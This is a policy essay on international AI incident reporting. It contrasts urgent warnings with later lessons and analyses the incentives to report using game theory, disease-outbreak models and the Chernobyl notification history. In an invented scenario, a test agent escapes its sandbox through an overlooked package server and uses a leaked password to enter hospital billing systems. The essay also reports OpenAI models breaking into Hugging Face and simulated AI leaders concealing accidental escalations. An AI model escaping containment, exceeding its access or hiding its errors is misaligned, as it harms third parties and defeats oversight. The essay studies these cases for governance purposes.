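# Warnings and lessons in cross-border AI incident reporting: two kinds of report and their incentives

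## What an incident report is for: warning others or teaching them

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system harms people, property or the environment, or comes close to doing so. An incident report tells a regulator, another company, the public or a foreign government about it. The practice is old in aviation and nuclear power but recent in AI. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026) found that by November 2025 only China, the European Union, South Korea and the US state of California had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI, which means systems with many different uses, such as large language models. Reports go to a national regulator in the EU and to the state government in California, but the harm, or the next developer about to make the same mistake, may be in another country.

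Take an invented case. A developer in country A is testing an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself, inside a closed environment. At 01:15 one Monday the agent finds that a server for downloading code packages also passes traffic to the open internet. An old log file contains a working password. With it the agent enters a cloud account, and from there the billing systems of several hospitals in country B. Engineers in A notice the traffic five hours later. By 07:00 the government of A could send this to its counterpart in B:

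> A test agent from a developer in our country has had internet access since 01:15 today and has entered hospital billing systems in yours. Its account name and the four network addresses it uses are listed below. Block them, and cancel every password that those systems share with the cloud provider. We do not yet know how the agent got out or whether other copies are running. A duty engineer will answer the number below at any hour.

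Five months later the same government could send, or publish, something quite different:

> The agent left the test environment through a package server that nobody had counted as an internet connection. The developer's monitoring software covered the agent's commands but not the server's traffic, so no alarm went off for five hours. The task rewarded the agent for each security flaw it found and did not limit where it could look. The developer has since cut the server off from the internet and put an alarm on outgoing traffic. Others who run similar package servers should check for the same gap.

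The Monday message is a containment report, or warning, which a state sends so that the receiver can act against harm that is still spreading or about to arrive. The later one is a learning report, or lesson, which a state sends so that others can understand how a failure happened and keep it from happening again. Country A, which holds the information, is the sending state, and whichever country would get it is the receiving state.

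| | Containment report (warning) | Learning report (lesson) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Limit harm that is under way or imminent | Prevent the same failure later |
| Content | Signs to look for, systems at risk, steps to take, a contact | Course of events, causes, safeguards that failed, repairs |
| Deadline | Hours, sometimes less | Weeks or months |
| Recipients | States in the path of the harm | Any state where similar systems run |
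| Receiver's next step | Block, disconnect, alert operators | Inspect its own systems, change designs, tests or rules |
| Loss of value | Fast; nothing remains once the harm has run its course | Slow; some value remains while similar systems are in use |

The last row matters most for what follows, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that from 02:00 the agent reaches ten more of country B's 200 hospital servers every hour. A warning at 07:00 leaves 150 servers to protect, one at noon leaves 100, and one at 22:00 leaves none. By then the action window, the time during which a warning still lets the receiver reduce its loss, has closed. Delaying the lesson by a month does harm only if another developer repeats the mistake in that month, and the extra time may make the analysis more accurate.

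A warning can also be written with much less evidence than a lesson. Hospitals in B can block a network address without knowing why the agent escaped. In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, says in its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) that understanding a failure can take weeks, and advises that every AI system have a short-term containment plan for the interval. For the lesson, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists evidence that investigators may want: logs of what users and agents did, changes to the system's task or permissions, and records of who approved which safeguard. A government that demands all this within a day will get guesses, but waiting for it would delay the warning until it was too late to help.

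A message is a warning if harm is on its way to the receiver and a lesson if it is not, so some messages are both. If developers in B run the same package server, a note about the gap is a warning to those who have an agent behind it at that moment and a lesson to the rest.

### How practitioners draw the line

People who work on AI incidents make a similar division but add a third purpose. In May 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incident management. NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026) includes Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by leading AI developers. The slides for his talk, Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), separate three activities. Information sharing is continuous, runs in many directions, and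 serves collective learning and prevention. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a public authority, due within a fixed period after the event, and serves oversight. Incident response contains and repairs the damage in real time.

In this scheme, a lesson counts as information sharing and a warning as response. Incident reporting in the Forum's narrow sense tells a regulator that something has happened, which is neither a lesson nor a warning. The regulator may then warn others, commission an analysis, impose a fine or do nothing. The Frontier Model Forum's longer brief of the same title, published two days before the workshop, makes the related point that a reporting channel does not give an authority the capacity to act on reports. It also cautions against deadlines that assume the root cause is already known, since these lead to premature and unreliable reports.

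The categories come from the Forum, not NIST. NIST's *Sketching the Problem Space*, a presentation at the same workshop, proposed two streams of work, one on attacks against AI systems and one on misuse and malfunction, and both concern response. The Forum also has an interest in where the lines fall, because its members would bear the burden of mandatory reporting and it runs a voluntary channel of the kind its brief recommends for most near misses and minor events. That is a reason to be careful with its advice on how much the law should require, but the distinction between containing harm and learning from it doesn't depend on that advice.

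Wei and Heim, who come to the subject from institutional design, support it indirectly. Wei and Heim (2025), in the longer version of their paper, describe any reporting system by seven dimensions, which they derived from the literature and from safety-critical industries in the United States:

- the policy goal
- who submits and who receives reports
- the type of incident (safety, rights or security)
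- how close the event came to harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- who knows the reporter's identity
- what the receiver does afterwards

Wei and Heim list two main policy goals, learning and accountability. They observe that few systems pursue both, because the two call for opposite designs, and a company that expects a fine will not volunteer its mistakes. Neither goal covers containment. Wei and Heim mention emergency response as another possible goal but exclude it because it entails "sharply different design considerations". They also left out industries whose reporting systems exist mainly for emergencies. Their framework is therefore a good guide to reports meant to teach lessons, but it offers little on reports meant to warn others.

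The choice of goal affects the other dimensions. An engineer who describes a mistake to help other developers may speak more freely if few people learn the engineer's name, but the hospitals in B need a name and a telephone number. The Monday warning also travels in an unusual direction, from one sovereign government to another that has no authority over it. The reports between governments that Wei and Heim include generally pass upward, from a state to a federal authority or from a national authority to an international body.

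Wei and Heim distinguish four stages by how close each is to harm. A *hazard* is a condition or capability that enables a system to cause harm, such as the agent's skill at using stolen passwords. A *situation* is a hazard in a setting where it could do damage, such as the same agent behind a leaky package server. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, as when the agent reaches the hospitals' login page and the password turns out to have expired. A *harm event* is the break-in itself. Near misses usually come too late to warn about, since the danger has passed, but people can learn nearly as much from them as from disasters. They reveal a *failure mode*, a particular way in which a system goes wrong and could go wrong again elsewhere. In this example, the failure mode is escape through a server that nobody thought of as an exit.

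Whether a near miss counts as an AI incident depends on the definition. Sidhu and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes events that nearly caused harm, whereas the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, requires that harm has occurred. They add that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. A system that counts only realised harm will lose lessons before it loses warnings.

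### Public goods, clubs and free-riding

Country A's published lesson is what economists call a public good, because a developer in country C can use it without leaving less for a developer in country D, and A has no practical way to keep either from reading it, even if they don't pay. Free-riding means using a public good while leaving others to supply it. A's developer paid for five months of investigation and put up with the embarrassment, while the developers in C and D paid nothing. By contrast, the account name and four network addresses in the Monday warning matter a great deal to hospitals in B and hardly at all to anyone else.

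Suppliers can sometimes create a club good, which many can share but from which the group can exclude non-contributors. The Frontier Model Forum's pool of safety information comes close. Its member firms signed an agreement in March 2025, and the Forum piloted the exchange among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information about vulnerabilities, threats, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, and recipients may use it only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member firms but describes none of them. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* announced a plan to try sharing with outsiders, beginning with other frontier developers. Access depends on membership, but the Forum's brief mentions no minimum contribution, so a member could presumably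 still take more than it gives.

### Coordination and collaboration

International relations theory has two models of when states will cooperate without a government above them. Both are games, meaning situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the other does.

In a coordination game, once the parties have settled on a solution, none of them gains by abandoning it unilaterally. Suppose countries A and B must choose a common format for urgent notices, and each prefers its own. If both use A's format, A gains 3 and B gains 2; if both use B's, A gains 2 and B gains 3; if they use different formats, the notices are unreadable and both get 0. The bargaining may be hard, but once both use A's format, B would fall from 2 to 0 by switching alone, so it stays. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, calls this a dilemma of common aversions, because the parties want to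 avoid the same outcome but prefer different ways of avoiding it. Such arrangements, including traffic lights, are self-enforcing in Stein's sense, meaning that a party that leaves is immediately worse off without anyone having to retaliate.

In a collaboration game, each party has an incentive to defect from an arrangement that would benefit both. Suppose each of two states can pay 3 for something that gives each of them a benefit of 2. If both pay, each receives 4 and ends with 1. If only one pays, it ends with −1 and the other with 2. If neither pays, both end with 0. Whatever the other does, a state is better off by 1 if it doesn't pay, so neither pays and both end with 0 when they could have had 1. This is the prisoners' dilemma, which Stein calls a dilemma of common interests, concluding that states can escape it only with some way to monitor for cheating and secure compliance.

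Repetition may help. Martin (1992), in *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, notes the standard result that cooperation can last in a repeated prisoners' dilemma if the parties value the future highly and can credibly threaten to retaliate. With the numbers above, a state that cheats gains 1 today but loses 1 in every later round if the other side never cooperates again. Cheating stops being worthwhile once a state values each round at least half as much as the one before. Stein doubted that international politics often meets such conditions, since states cannot count on the game continuing forever and fear exploitation strongly when the stakes are high. Retaliation also requires the other side to notice the cheating, and a state that withholds a lesson may also conceal the incident it came from.

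Martin argues that multilateral organisations can be an efficient answer to coordination problems but not to collaboration problems. In *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, Snidal (1985) objected to the habit of treating every cooperation problem as a prisoners' dilemma, and showed that the two games have different implications for how stable and formal an international arrangement will be. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, writes that the scholars who brought these games into the field held that cooperation is harder in the prisoners' dilemma and implied that such cases are also more common. If warnings resemble coordination problems and lessons resemble collaboration problems, an agreed format and a list of contacts may do much to get warnings shared but will not do the same for lessons.

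Neither game fits a single warning exactly, because both are symmetrical and on that Monday country A knows something that country B does not. Their positions even out only if B may be the one with the news next time. The resemblance therefore has to be argued for, and the argument depends on who gains from each kind of report and who bears the work, lost business or blame. The remaining question is which kind of report is mainly required by the duties that now bind AI developers and governments.

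## How a warning gives the receiving state a stake, and what the sending state weighs

The value of a warning to country B depends on four quantities: p, the chance that the harm arrives; L, the loss if it does; f(t), the share of that loss that B can still avoid after a delay of t; and k, the cost of the precautions. The warning is worth

max(0, p × f(t) × L − k)

The value never falls below zero because B can always ignore the message.

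Suppose p = 0.3, L = 1,000 and k = 40, and the warning comes early enough for B to avoid 80 per cent of the damage (f = 0.8). Precautions then save 0.3 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 240 on average and cost 40, so the warning is worth 200. If delay cuts f to 0.1, precautions save only 30 and still cost 40, so B does better to take none and the warning is worth nothing.

The action window therefore closes before the harm is complete. In the hospital example, the agent takes 5 per cent of B's servers every hour from 02:00, so f is 0.8 at 06:00 and 0.1 at 20:00. With the numbers above, each hour of delay reduces the warning's value by 15. The value reaches zero at about 19:20, although the agent doesn't reach the last server until 22:00.

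B also needs little evidence to justify precautions. With f at 0.8, they are worth their cost as soon as p exceeds 0.05. At p = 0.3, B should take them even though it will spend 40 for nothing seven times out of ten. But p is B's own estimate after reading the message, and it will be low if the sender has a record of false alarms. The formula also assumes that B would otherwise have done nothing. If B's engineers have already seen the intrusion and blocked the addresses, the message comes too late to help, however fast A sent it.

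A country with 200 at stake has good reason to prepare before an incident. It can demand notice, by treaty or as a condition of access to its market. It can also staff a duty desk to pass on warnings. If each hour of earlier warning is worth 15, a desk that gets the message to the hospitals three hours sooner is worth 45 in a single incident. The United States and Russia keep such desks for nuclear matters. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports that the staff test the line with human contact every two hours, but concedes that the centres' contribution to reducing risk is hard to measure.

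B can also offer aid, promise to send warnings in return, and watch for signs that A is hiding something. All three are attempts to change A's decision, because A holds the information and does not count B's 200 when it weighs its own gains and losses.

### The sending state's accounts

Country A has four possible reasons to send the Monday message. Other states or an international body may give aid to a state that reports. Early help may limit the damage in A. B may warn A next time. And if A keeps quiet, somebody may find out and punish A. A weighs these reasons against the reporting penalty, the harm that other parties' reactions (trade bans, lost business, blame) do to a state that reports. This penalty can be large. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007) puts Peru's losses in food sales and tourism at $790 million after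 it reported cholera in 1991.

A reports only if the four reasons together exceed the penalty. Suppose A's accounts look like this:

| Item | Value to country A |
|---|---|
| Aid | 10 |
| Harm avoided at home | 15 |
| Future warnings in return | 20 |
| Expected penalty for concealment | 20 |
| Total in favour of reporting | 65 |
| Reporting penalty | 90 |

Without aid, A stays silent, even though the warning is worth 200 to B. If B gives A 30 in aid for reporting, A has 95 in favor of reporting and 90 against, so it reports, and B still gains 170. Any payment of more than 25 and less than 200 would leave both countries better off. B's stake therefore doesn't motivate A by itself, but it gives B a reason to pay A to report.

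B could spend the money on detection instead. The 20 for concealment might be a one-in-five chance of discovery multiplied by a punishment of 100. If better monitoring raises the chance to one in two, the 20 becomes 50, the total rises to 95, and A reports without extra aid. Receivers do sometimes learn of AI incidents by their own means. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes a cluster of incidents linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, that were discovered through intelligence work, journalism and outside audits rather than through data from the AI systems involved. However, discovery does little to deter concealment if no penalty follows. For disease outbreaks, One Health Trust (2011), a research organisation, concluded that countries pay no penalty for failing to report. Without a penalty, A's total falls to 45, and B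 would have to add more than 45 to get its warning.

B cannot negotiate the payment on the Monday morning. It doesn't know that there is anything to buy, A can hardly describe what it has without giving it away, and every hour of haggling costs 15. The offer therefore has to be in place beforehand, in a treaty or in the rules of a fund. A also has to believe that B will pay, because B no longer needs to once it has read the warning. If ten countries stand to gain from the same warning, each may leave the payment to the other nine. This problem fits the description of outbreak warnings as global public goods in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Laxminarayan and Malani, 2006).

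### Malani and Laxminarayan's reporting game

Malani and Laxminarayan (2011), in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, model this choice for a government that has found signs of an epidemic. They use a signalling game, in which one player has private information and the others draw conclusions from what that player does. Their 2007 working version gives the equations.

The game has three players. The source country may have an outbreak. Its trading partners, which act as a single player, can refuse to trade with it. The World Health Organization (WHO) can send medical help but has no power to punish. The partners and WHO want roughly the same thing but cannot coordinate.

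Only the source country knows how likely an outbreak is on its territory, how much it spends on looking for one, and what its tests have found. Its evidence is imperfect, since a test can miss an outbreak (a false negative) or signal one that isn't there (a false positive). The country can prove a positive result to others, but a negative result is easy to fake and so proves nothing. Play runs as follows:

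1. WHO offers a subsidy for disease surveillance, and the country decides how much of its own money to add.
2. An outbreak, meaning a small number of infections in one place, occurs or does not. The more the country has spent, the more likely it is to detect one.
3. If the test is positive, the country decides whether to report.
4. If it reports, WHO sends medical help and, at the same moment, trading partners impose sanctions.
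5. The outbreak dies out or becomes an epidemic. Medical help makes an epidemic less likely, and sanctions reduce the number of deaths abroad if one occurs.

In its payoff, the source country counts its spending on surveillance, its own deaths and its lost trade as losses, but gives no weight to deaths abroad. The partners count deaths among their own people and the trade they give up, which in the model equals the trade the source country loses. WHO counts deaths in all countries and its own spending.

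Call the source country's loss in an epidemic y, the drop in the chance of an epidemic that medical help brings Δ, and the sanctions that follow a report S. If tests never give false alarms, a country with a positive result reports when

S ≤ Δ × y

Suppose an epidemic would cause the country losses of 100, and medical help would cut the probability of an epidemic from 0.5 to 0.2. Reporting, which brings that help, then reduces the country's expected losses by 30. If reporting also brings sanctions that cause losses of 40, the country stays silent. The 30 corresponds to the first two entries in country A's accounts, aid and harm avoided at home. The other two entries have no counterpart in the model, because the game lasts one round, so nobody can return the favour, and Malani and Laxminarayan assume that nobody will punish a country that has just been through an epidemic.

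This version has two possible equilibria, outcomes in which no player gains by changing its own choice. Either every country with a positive test reports or none does, because countries differ only in their likelihood of an outbreak, and that likelihood does not appear in the condition for reporting.

WHO can do little to move the players from silence to reporting. After a report, WHO does best by sending whatever help saves the most lives for the money, so it can't credibly threaten to withhold help from an uncooperative country. Trading partners can't credibly promise mild sanctions either, since after the report they will choose whatever protects them best. The surveillance subsidy doesn't affect the decision because the country has already spent it. Country B's promise of 30 isn't credible to A either, unless something outside a single round backs it, such as a binding agreement or a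 reputation to lose.

### Why some sanctions do not discourage reporting

Trading partners don't always wait for a report. They know that tests miss outbreaks and that governments hide them, so they may restrict trade with a country that has reported nothing. In 2005, for instance, Vietnam banned poultry from 16 countries over avian influenza. If a silent country already bears pre-emptive sanctions R, the condition becomes

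S − R ≤ Δ × y

With S at 40 and R at 15, reporting harms the country only 25 more than silence does. The gain is still 30, so the country reports. Sanctions discourage reporting when they follow a report and encourage it when they fall on countries that stay silent.

This complicates an old approach to the reporting penalty. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* describes a "classical regime", dating to the international sanitary conference of 1851, in which states must report outbreaks and must also limit health measures that harm trade. In the model, a limit on S alone would make reporting more attractive but leave the partners less protected, while a limit on R would make silence more attractive. A 2009 article on the research, published in the magazine *Resources*, advises that medical help and perhaps payments to offset sanctions would be useful, but that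 limits on sanctions would not, least of all limits on those that stem from fear of undetected outbreaks.

Pre-emptive sanctions also give WHO a new instrument, the audit. Partners that cannot tell safe countries from risky ones set R according to the average risk. A country safer than average wants to prove it, and can do so by accepting a WHO audit, but it can then no longer hide a positive test. Once the safest countries accept audits, the average risk among the rest rises, and so do the sanctions on them. This gives the next-safest countries a reason to accept audits too. Under certain conditions, the process continues until only the riskiest country remains unaudited, and countries that would never have reported voluntarily are bound to report.

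False positives make a third outcome possible, in which some countries report and others do not. Each country must now multiply its gain from reporting by the chance that a positive result is true. Suppose a test detects 90 per cent of outbreaks and gives a false alarm in 2 per cent of cases where there is none. In a country with a 20 per cent risk of an outbreak, a positive result is right about 92 times in 100, so the gain from reporting is 0.92 × 30, or about 28. This exceeds the cost of 25, so the country reports. In a country with a 5 per cent risk, a positive result is right only about 70 times in 100, so the gain falls to about 21 and the country does not report.

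A better test can make this problem worse. When reports become more reliable, partners react to them more strongly and worry less about countries that have reported nothing. Suppose that a perfect test lets WHO target more help, raising the gain from 30 to 33, while S rises to 48 and R falls to 10. The loss from reporting is now 38 greater than the loss from silence, which outweighs the gain of 33, so even the high-risk country, which used to report, keeps quiet. Malani and Laxminarayan stress that a better test can have this effect but need not.

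A rumour of an outbreak, which the government doesn't control, raises the sanctions on a country that says nothing, and so narrows the gap between the sanctions for silence and those for reporting. More accurate rumours are therefore less likely than more accurate tests to discourage disclosure. They may also correct a false alarm by indicating that there was no outbreak.

The model simplifies by treating trading partners as a single group. Ge (2025), writing on WHO, argues that states' reactions to such information depend on their political and economic ties with the country concerned, so the same report may harm one government far more than another. The model is also purely theoretical, though Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, later tested its reasoning about incentives against meningitis reports from 54 African countries.

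### Why a state may prefer not to look

A government can report only what it has found, and the penalty for reporting affects how hard it looks. In the model, detecting an outbreak is worth whatever the country gains by reporting it, so a country that intends to stay silent has no reason to build a laboratory to detect one. Suppose the chance of an outbreak is 0.2 and a new laboratory would raise the chance of detection by 0.5. If reporting leaves the country 5 ahead, as in the example with R at 15, the laboratory is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.5. If milder sanctions left it 20 ahead, the laboratory would be worth 2. The country would build a laboratory that costs 1 only in the second case.

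That last result assumes that the country cannot control an outbreak with its own resources. If it can, it will look for outbreaks even if it never means to tell anyone. Capacity to respond therefore encourages surveillance, but a country that expects to control an outbreak, alone or with outside help, does less to prevent one. Resources compares this problem to bank bailouts. Countries also have less reason to look for diseases that spread very fast or very slowly, since early detection helps less in either case. Sanctions proportional to an outbreak's size when it is reported would encourage governments to look early and report early.

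Much of this applies to AI. A government that doesn't require developers to monitor their test agents will seldom have a warning to send, and it may prefer it that way. It also depends on reports from companies, which face a penalty of their own for reporting. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warns that even the incidents AI laboratories identify may not reach the authorities or the public (CNAS, 2026). If the authorities don't hear of an incident, they can't warn a foreign government, even if they would gladly have done so.

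Country A's decision differs from that of a country reporting an epidemic in two ways, the first of which discourages a warning while the second favours one. First, an epidemic normally strikes the source country first, which gives its government a strong reason to want help. The escaped agent may do all its damage in foreign hospitals, in which case a warning would prevent almost no harm in A. Second, the measures that protect a receiving country from disease often hurt the sender, because a closed border stops tourism as well as infected travellers. B can block four network addresses at no cost to A's economy. A fears instead that B's hospitals will cancel their contracts with A's technology companies or that B's regulators will ban those companies' products. B can promise not to do either and still protect its hospitals, provided that the products themselves are not the danger.

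### When an accident looks like an attack

Country A may also want to send the message so that the break-in isn't mistaken for a deliberate attack by its government, a reason the disease model leaves out. To the hospitals, an agent that breaks in with a stolen password looks like a hostile intruder. In July 2026 Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, went to the FBI about a break-in without knowing who or what was responsible, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). The intruders were two of OpenAI's models. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, places OpenAI's announcement in the week after the attack. Both companies are American. If the victim had been in a rival country, its government would have spent those days wondering whether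 the United States was behind the break-in.

How a government responds in such a case depends heavily on whom it blames. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run four times at RAND, a US research organisation, with 50 participants in all, including current and former officials. The players, acting as the US president's senior security advisers, first learned of a huge cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out. The players said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States should then move to pre-empt China in places such as the Taiwan Strait. But if a rogue agent was responsible, the United States would need China's rapid cooperation to lock down networks, and they saw no way to do both at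 once. These were two-hour discussions among Americans about an invented crisis, so they can't show how likely a real mistake is, but they suggest how much could depend on an explanation in the first few days.

A should count that danger when deciding whether to report. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that B mistakes the accident for an attack and retaliates, causing A harm of 600. A prompt notice that removed this risk would be worth 30 to A. Adding this to the original 65 gives 95, which exceeds the reporting penalty of 90, so A reports without any extra payment from B.

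A gains most from warning B when B can trace the intrusion to A on its own but can't tell whether it was intended. If B could never trace it, a notice would only create suspicion. If B could see at once that no human had ordered the break-in, A would have little to explain.

A also needs B to believe that the incident was an accident, which a real attacker would readily claim too. The technical details in the Monday message make A's claim more credible, because a spy who handed over the account name and all four addresses would lose the access that the operation depended on. They don't prove it, since an attacker could give up one means of access and keep another. A could strengthen its case by letting B's engineers inspect the agent's logs, but that would reveal more about its developer's systems and might raise the reporting penalty.

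The United States and the Soviet Union acted on this motive during the Cold War. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) contains their treaty and traces it to the fear that a malfunction or a misinterpreted incident could set off a nuclear war. Each side agreed to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each had to act in a way that made misinterpretation less likely. The treaty offers no aid or payment for a notice, but because the two states could destroy each other, the danger of a mistake was reason enough to agree.

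A state may be slow to send a warning even when it has a written agreement and a motive to send one quickly. After an Indian missile strayed into Pakistan in March 2022, India was slow to explain. APLN's *An Accidental Missile Launch and a Lesson for Indian Communications* suggests that officials may have wanted to establish the facts internally first. That is understandable, but it applies the standard of a lesson to a message meant mainly to tell the other side that nobody intended an attack.

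*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a similar pattern in 21 simulated nuclear crises in which language models played the leaders of opposing states. Accidental escalation occurred in 18 of them. The models did not disclose their accidents, even though their prompts raised the possibility, and their opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. The models' silence may have been a calculated choice or a limit on how they communicate. This behavior is weak evidence about human governments, but it would be more relevant if governments let such models advise them in a crisis.

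### Coordination or collaboration

Whether warning is a coordination problem or a collaboration problem depends on which reasons lead A to warn. The report itself brings A aid and helps it avoid harm at home, benefits worth 25 in the original example. Future warnings and punishment for concealment come later, and only if other states keep track of who reported and respond accordingly.

If the reporting penalty were 20 instead of 90, A would gain from reporting regardless of what B did afterwards. The two countries would still have to settle whom to call, in what format, and about which events. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* illustrates the last task by testing criteria on ten past cases. Under its criteria, a state-linked group's use of an AI coding tool for espionage in several countries qualifies for international escalation. OpenAI's alleged failure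 to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting does not, because the AI system was a possible means of detection and not a cause. Governments may disagree about where to draw such lines, but that is a coordination problem, which *Coordination and collaboration* describes as solvable by conventions.

At a penalty of 90, A loses 65 on the day it reports. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be the one with the news. If both always report, each gains (200 − 65) / 2 = 67.5 per incident on average, and if neither ever does, each gains nothing. Both therefore want the agreement, but each would rather stay silent when it has the news. This is a collaboration problem, so the parties need either ways to detect and punish silence or a reliable source of aid. Fear of being taken for an attacker can turn a collaboration problem into a coordination problem, but only if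 it alone outweighs the loss of 65. Rivals with strong AI industries are most likely to feel this fear, which may help explain why, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*, Washington put such attacks on the agenda for a summit in September 2026.

Many pairs of countries are less evenly matched. Suppose that A has most of the developers and is the one with news to share in nine incidents out of ten. A would then lose an average of 38.5 per incident by exchanging warnings (0.1 × 200 − 0.9 × 65 = −38.5), and would refuse the agreement even if it trusted B completely. B would gain an average of 173.5, more than four times A's loss, so it could compensate A with money, technical help or a promise not to punish A's companies for what they disclose.

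## What disease and nuclear-accident notification show about warnings

Governments have been obliged to warn one another about certain diseases since the nineteenth century and about nuclear accidents since 1986. Like country A, the state with the news has often expected to lose by sharing it. Other states have tried to encourage reporting by offering aid and limiting their own reactions, and they have built networks that can detect the harm without that state's help. Their experience is a useful test of the reasoning so far, although the record omits incidents that governments successfully kept secret.

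### The days after Chernobyl

Reactor 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded at 01:23 Moscow time on Saturday 26 April 1986. Most of the crew's instruments could not register such high radiation, and the shift chief at first assumed that the reactor was intact. By Sunday morning the authorities knew this was wrong. A government commission had ordered the evacuation of Pripyat, the town beside the plant, with buses to start leaving at 14:00, but the Soviet government had not told any other country about the accident.

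Sweden learned of the Chernobyl accident by chance. Shortly before 7 a.m. on Monday (9 a.m. in Moscow), a radiation monitor at the Forsmark nuclear plant north of Stockholm went off when the first employee walked in and, according to the Ukrainian newspaper Kyiv Post, again for everyone who followed. The staff assumed that their own plant was leaking. Time reported that they lined up some 600 workers and that a Geiger counter showed heavy contamination on their clothes. In an account on the website of Laka, a Dutch nuclear energy archive, Forsmark's radiology supervisor recalled that it took until about 3:30 p.m. to rule out the plant as the source.

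Meanwhile Christer Persson, a meteorologist, had used a research model to trace the air over Forsmark back to the south-western Soviet Union. Persson could not reach the radiation protection institute by telephone, so he faxed the result. A defence researcher who normally monitored nuclear weapons tests concluded that the material came from a power plant. Schmemann reported in the New York Times article *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant* that a Swedish diplomat in Moscow then telephoned three Soviet agencies, and all three said they had no explanation. Sweden told Moscow that it was about to file an alert with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear matters. At 21:00 Moscow time a Soviet television newsreader read out four sentences about an accident.

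The Soviet announcement came almost 68 hours after the explosion, 31 hours after the time set for the evacuation and about 12 hours after the alarm at Forsmark. Confusion at the plant may explain part of the first day's delay, but not the rest. Embarrassment was the more likely motive. The Soviet Union had never before acknowledged a nuclear accident, and its press agency followed the announcement with a dispatch about mishaps at American plants. The prospect of aid had little influence, since Washington offered medical and scientific help and the Soviet Union did not request it at first.

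The silence probably did little harm in Scandinavia. Officials there measured radiation 30 to 40 per cent above normal in Sweden and six times normal in parts of Finland, and judged it harmless. Countries nearer the plant were at greater risk. Poland began to hand out iodine on 29 April and reached more than ten million children. Iodine keeps the thyroid gland from absorbing radioactive iodine, but it works best when taken shortly before exposure or within a few hours afterwards. A notice on Sunday afternoon would have reached Warsaw about when the cloud did, instead of two days later.

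Sweden's instruments made further denial pointless, but only after the fallout had landed. Detection by the receiving country is therefore more useful for punishing a country that stays silent than as a substitute for a warning.

### What the Convention requires

IAEA members adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months to the day after the explosion. Under the text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a state must send notice if three conditions hold:

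- The accident involves a listed facility or activity, such as a reactor, a waste store or a shipment of nuclear fuel.
- Radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape.
- The release has crossed a border, or may do so, and could matter for radiological safety in another state.

The state must then "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the countries that the release may reach of what happened, when and where. It can notify those countries directly or through the IAEA. It must "promptly" send more detailed information, with updates as the emergency develops. The IAEA must pass the first notice on to all parties and member states, and it gives them the details on request. Every party must keep a contact point open at all hours.

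The required details correspond closely to what Poland lacked in April 1986:

| Information the Convention requires | Soviet statement of 28 April 1986 |
|---|---|
| Time, place and nature of the accident | Place and a damaged reactor, but no time |
| Assumed or established cause, and likely course | Nothing |
| Type, quantity and height of the release | Nothing; no mention of radiation |
| Weather data for forecasting its path | Nothing |
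| Results of radiation monitoring | Nothing |
| Protective measures outside the plant | "Aid" for those affected; no mention of the evacuation |
| Predicted behaviour of the release | Nothing |

Western diplomats who spoke to UPI (1986), a news agency, had to guess from the wording that the accident was serious.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident covers warnings. A state reporting an accident has to provide only the data it has at the time, and it can give an assumed cause. It doesn't have to explain later which safeguards failed; separate arrangements for sharing operating experience cover those explanations.

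The nuclear-accident notification treaty leaves much to the judgment of the notifying state. It doesn't define "forthwith" or "promptly" in hours. The state where the accident happened is the first to judge whether a release could matter to its neighbours, and the treaty sets no radiation level above which it must conclude that it could. Notice of other nuclear accidents is voluntary. If two states disagree, they consult, and after a year either may take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless one of them opted out of that procedure when it joined. The treaty sets no fine for failing to notify, offers no payment for notifying, and places no limit on how other countries may react to a notice. A companion treaty, adopted on the same day, covers requests for assistance.

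One provision does help a country detect an accident itself. A country with no nuclear activities that borders a nuclear state outside the Convention can ask the IAEA to study setting up a radiation monitoring system for it. The drafters evidently expected that some neighbours would not join the Convention and would not report accidents.

### Fukushima and an unclaimed cloud

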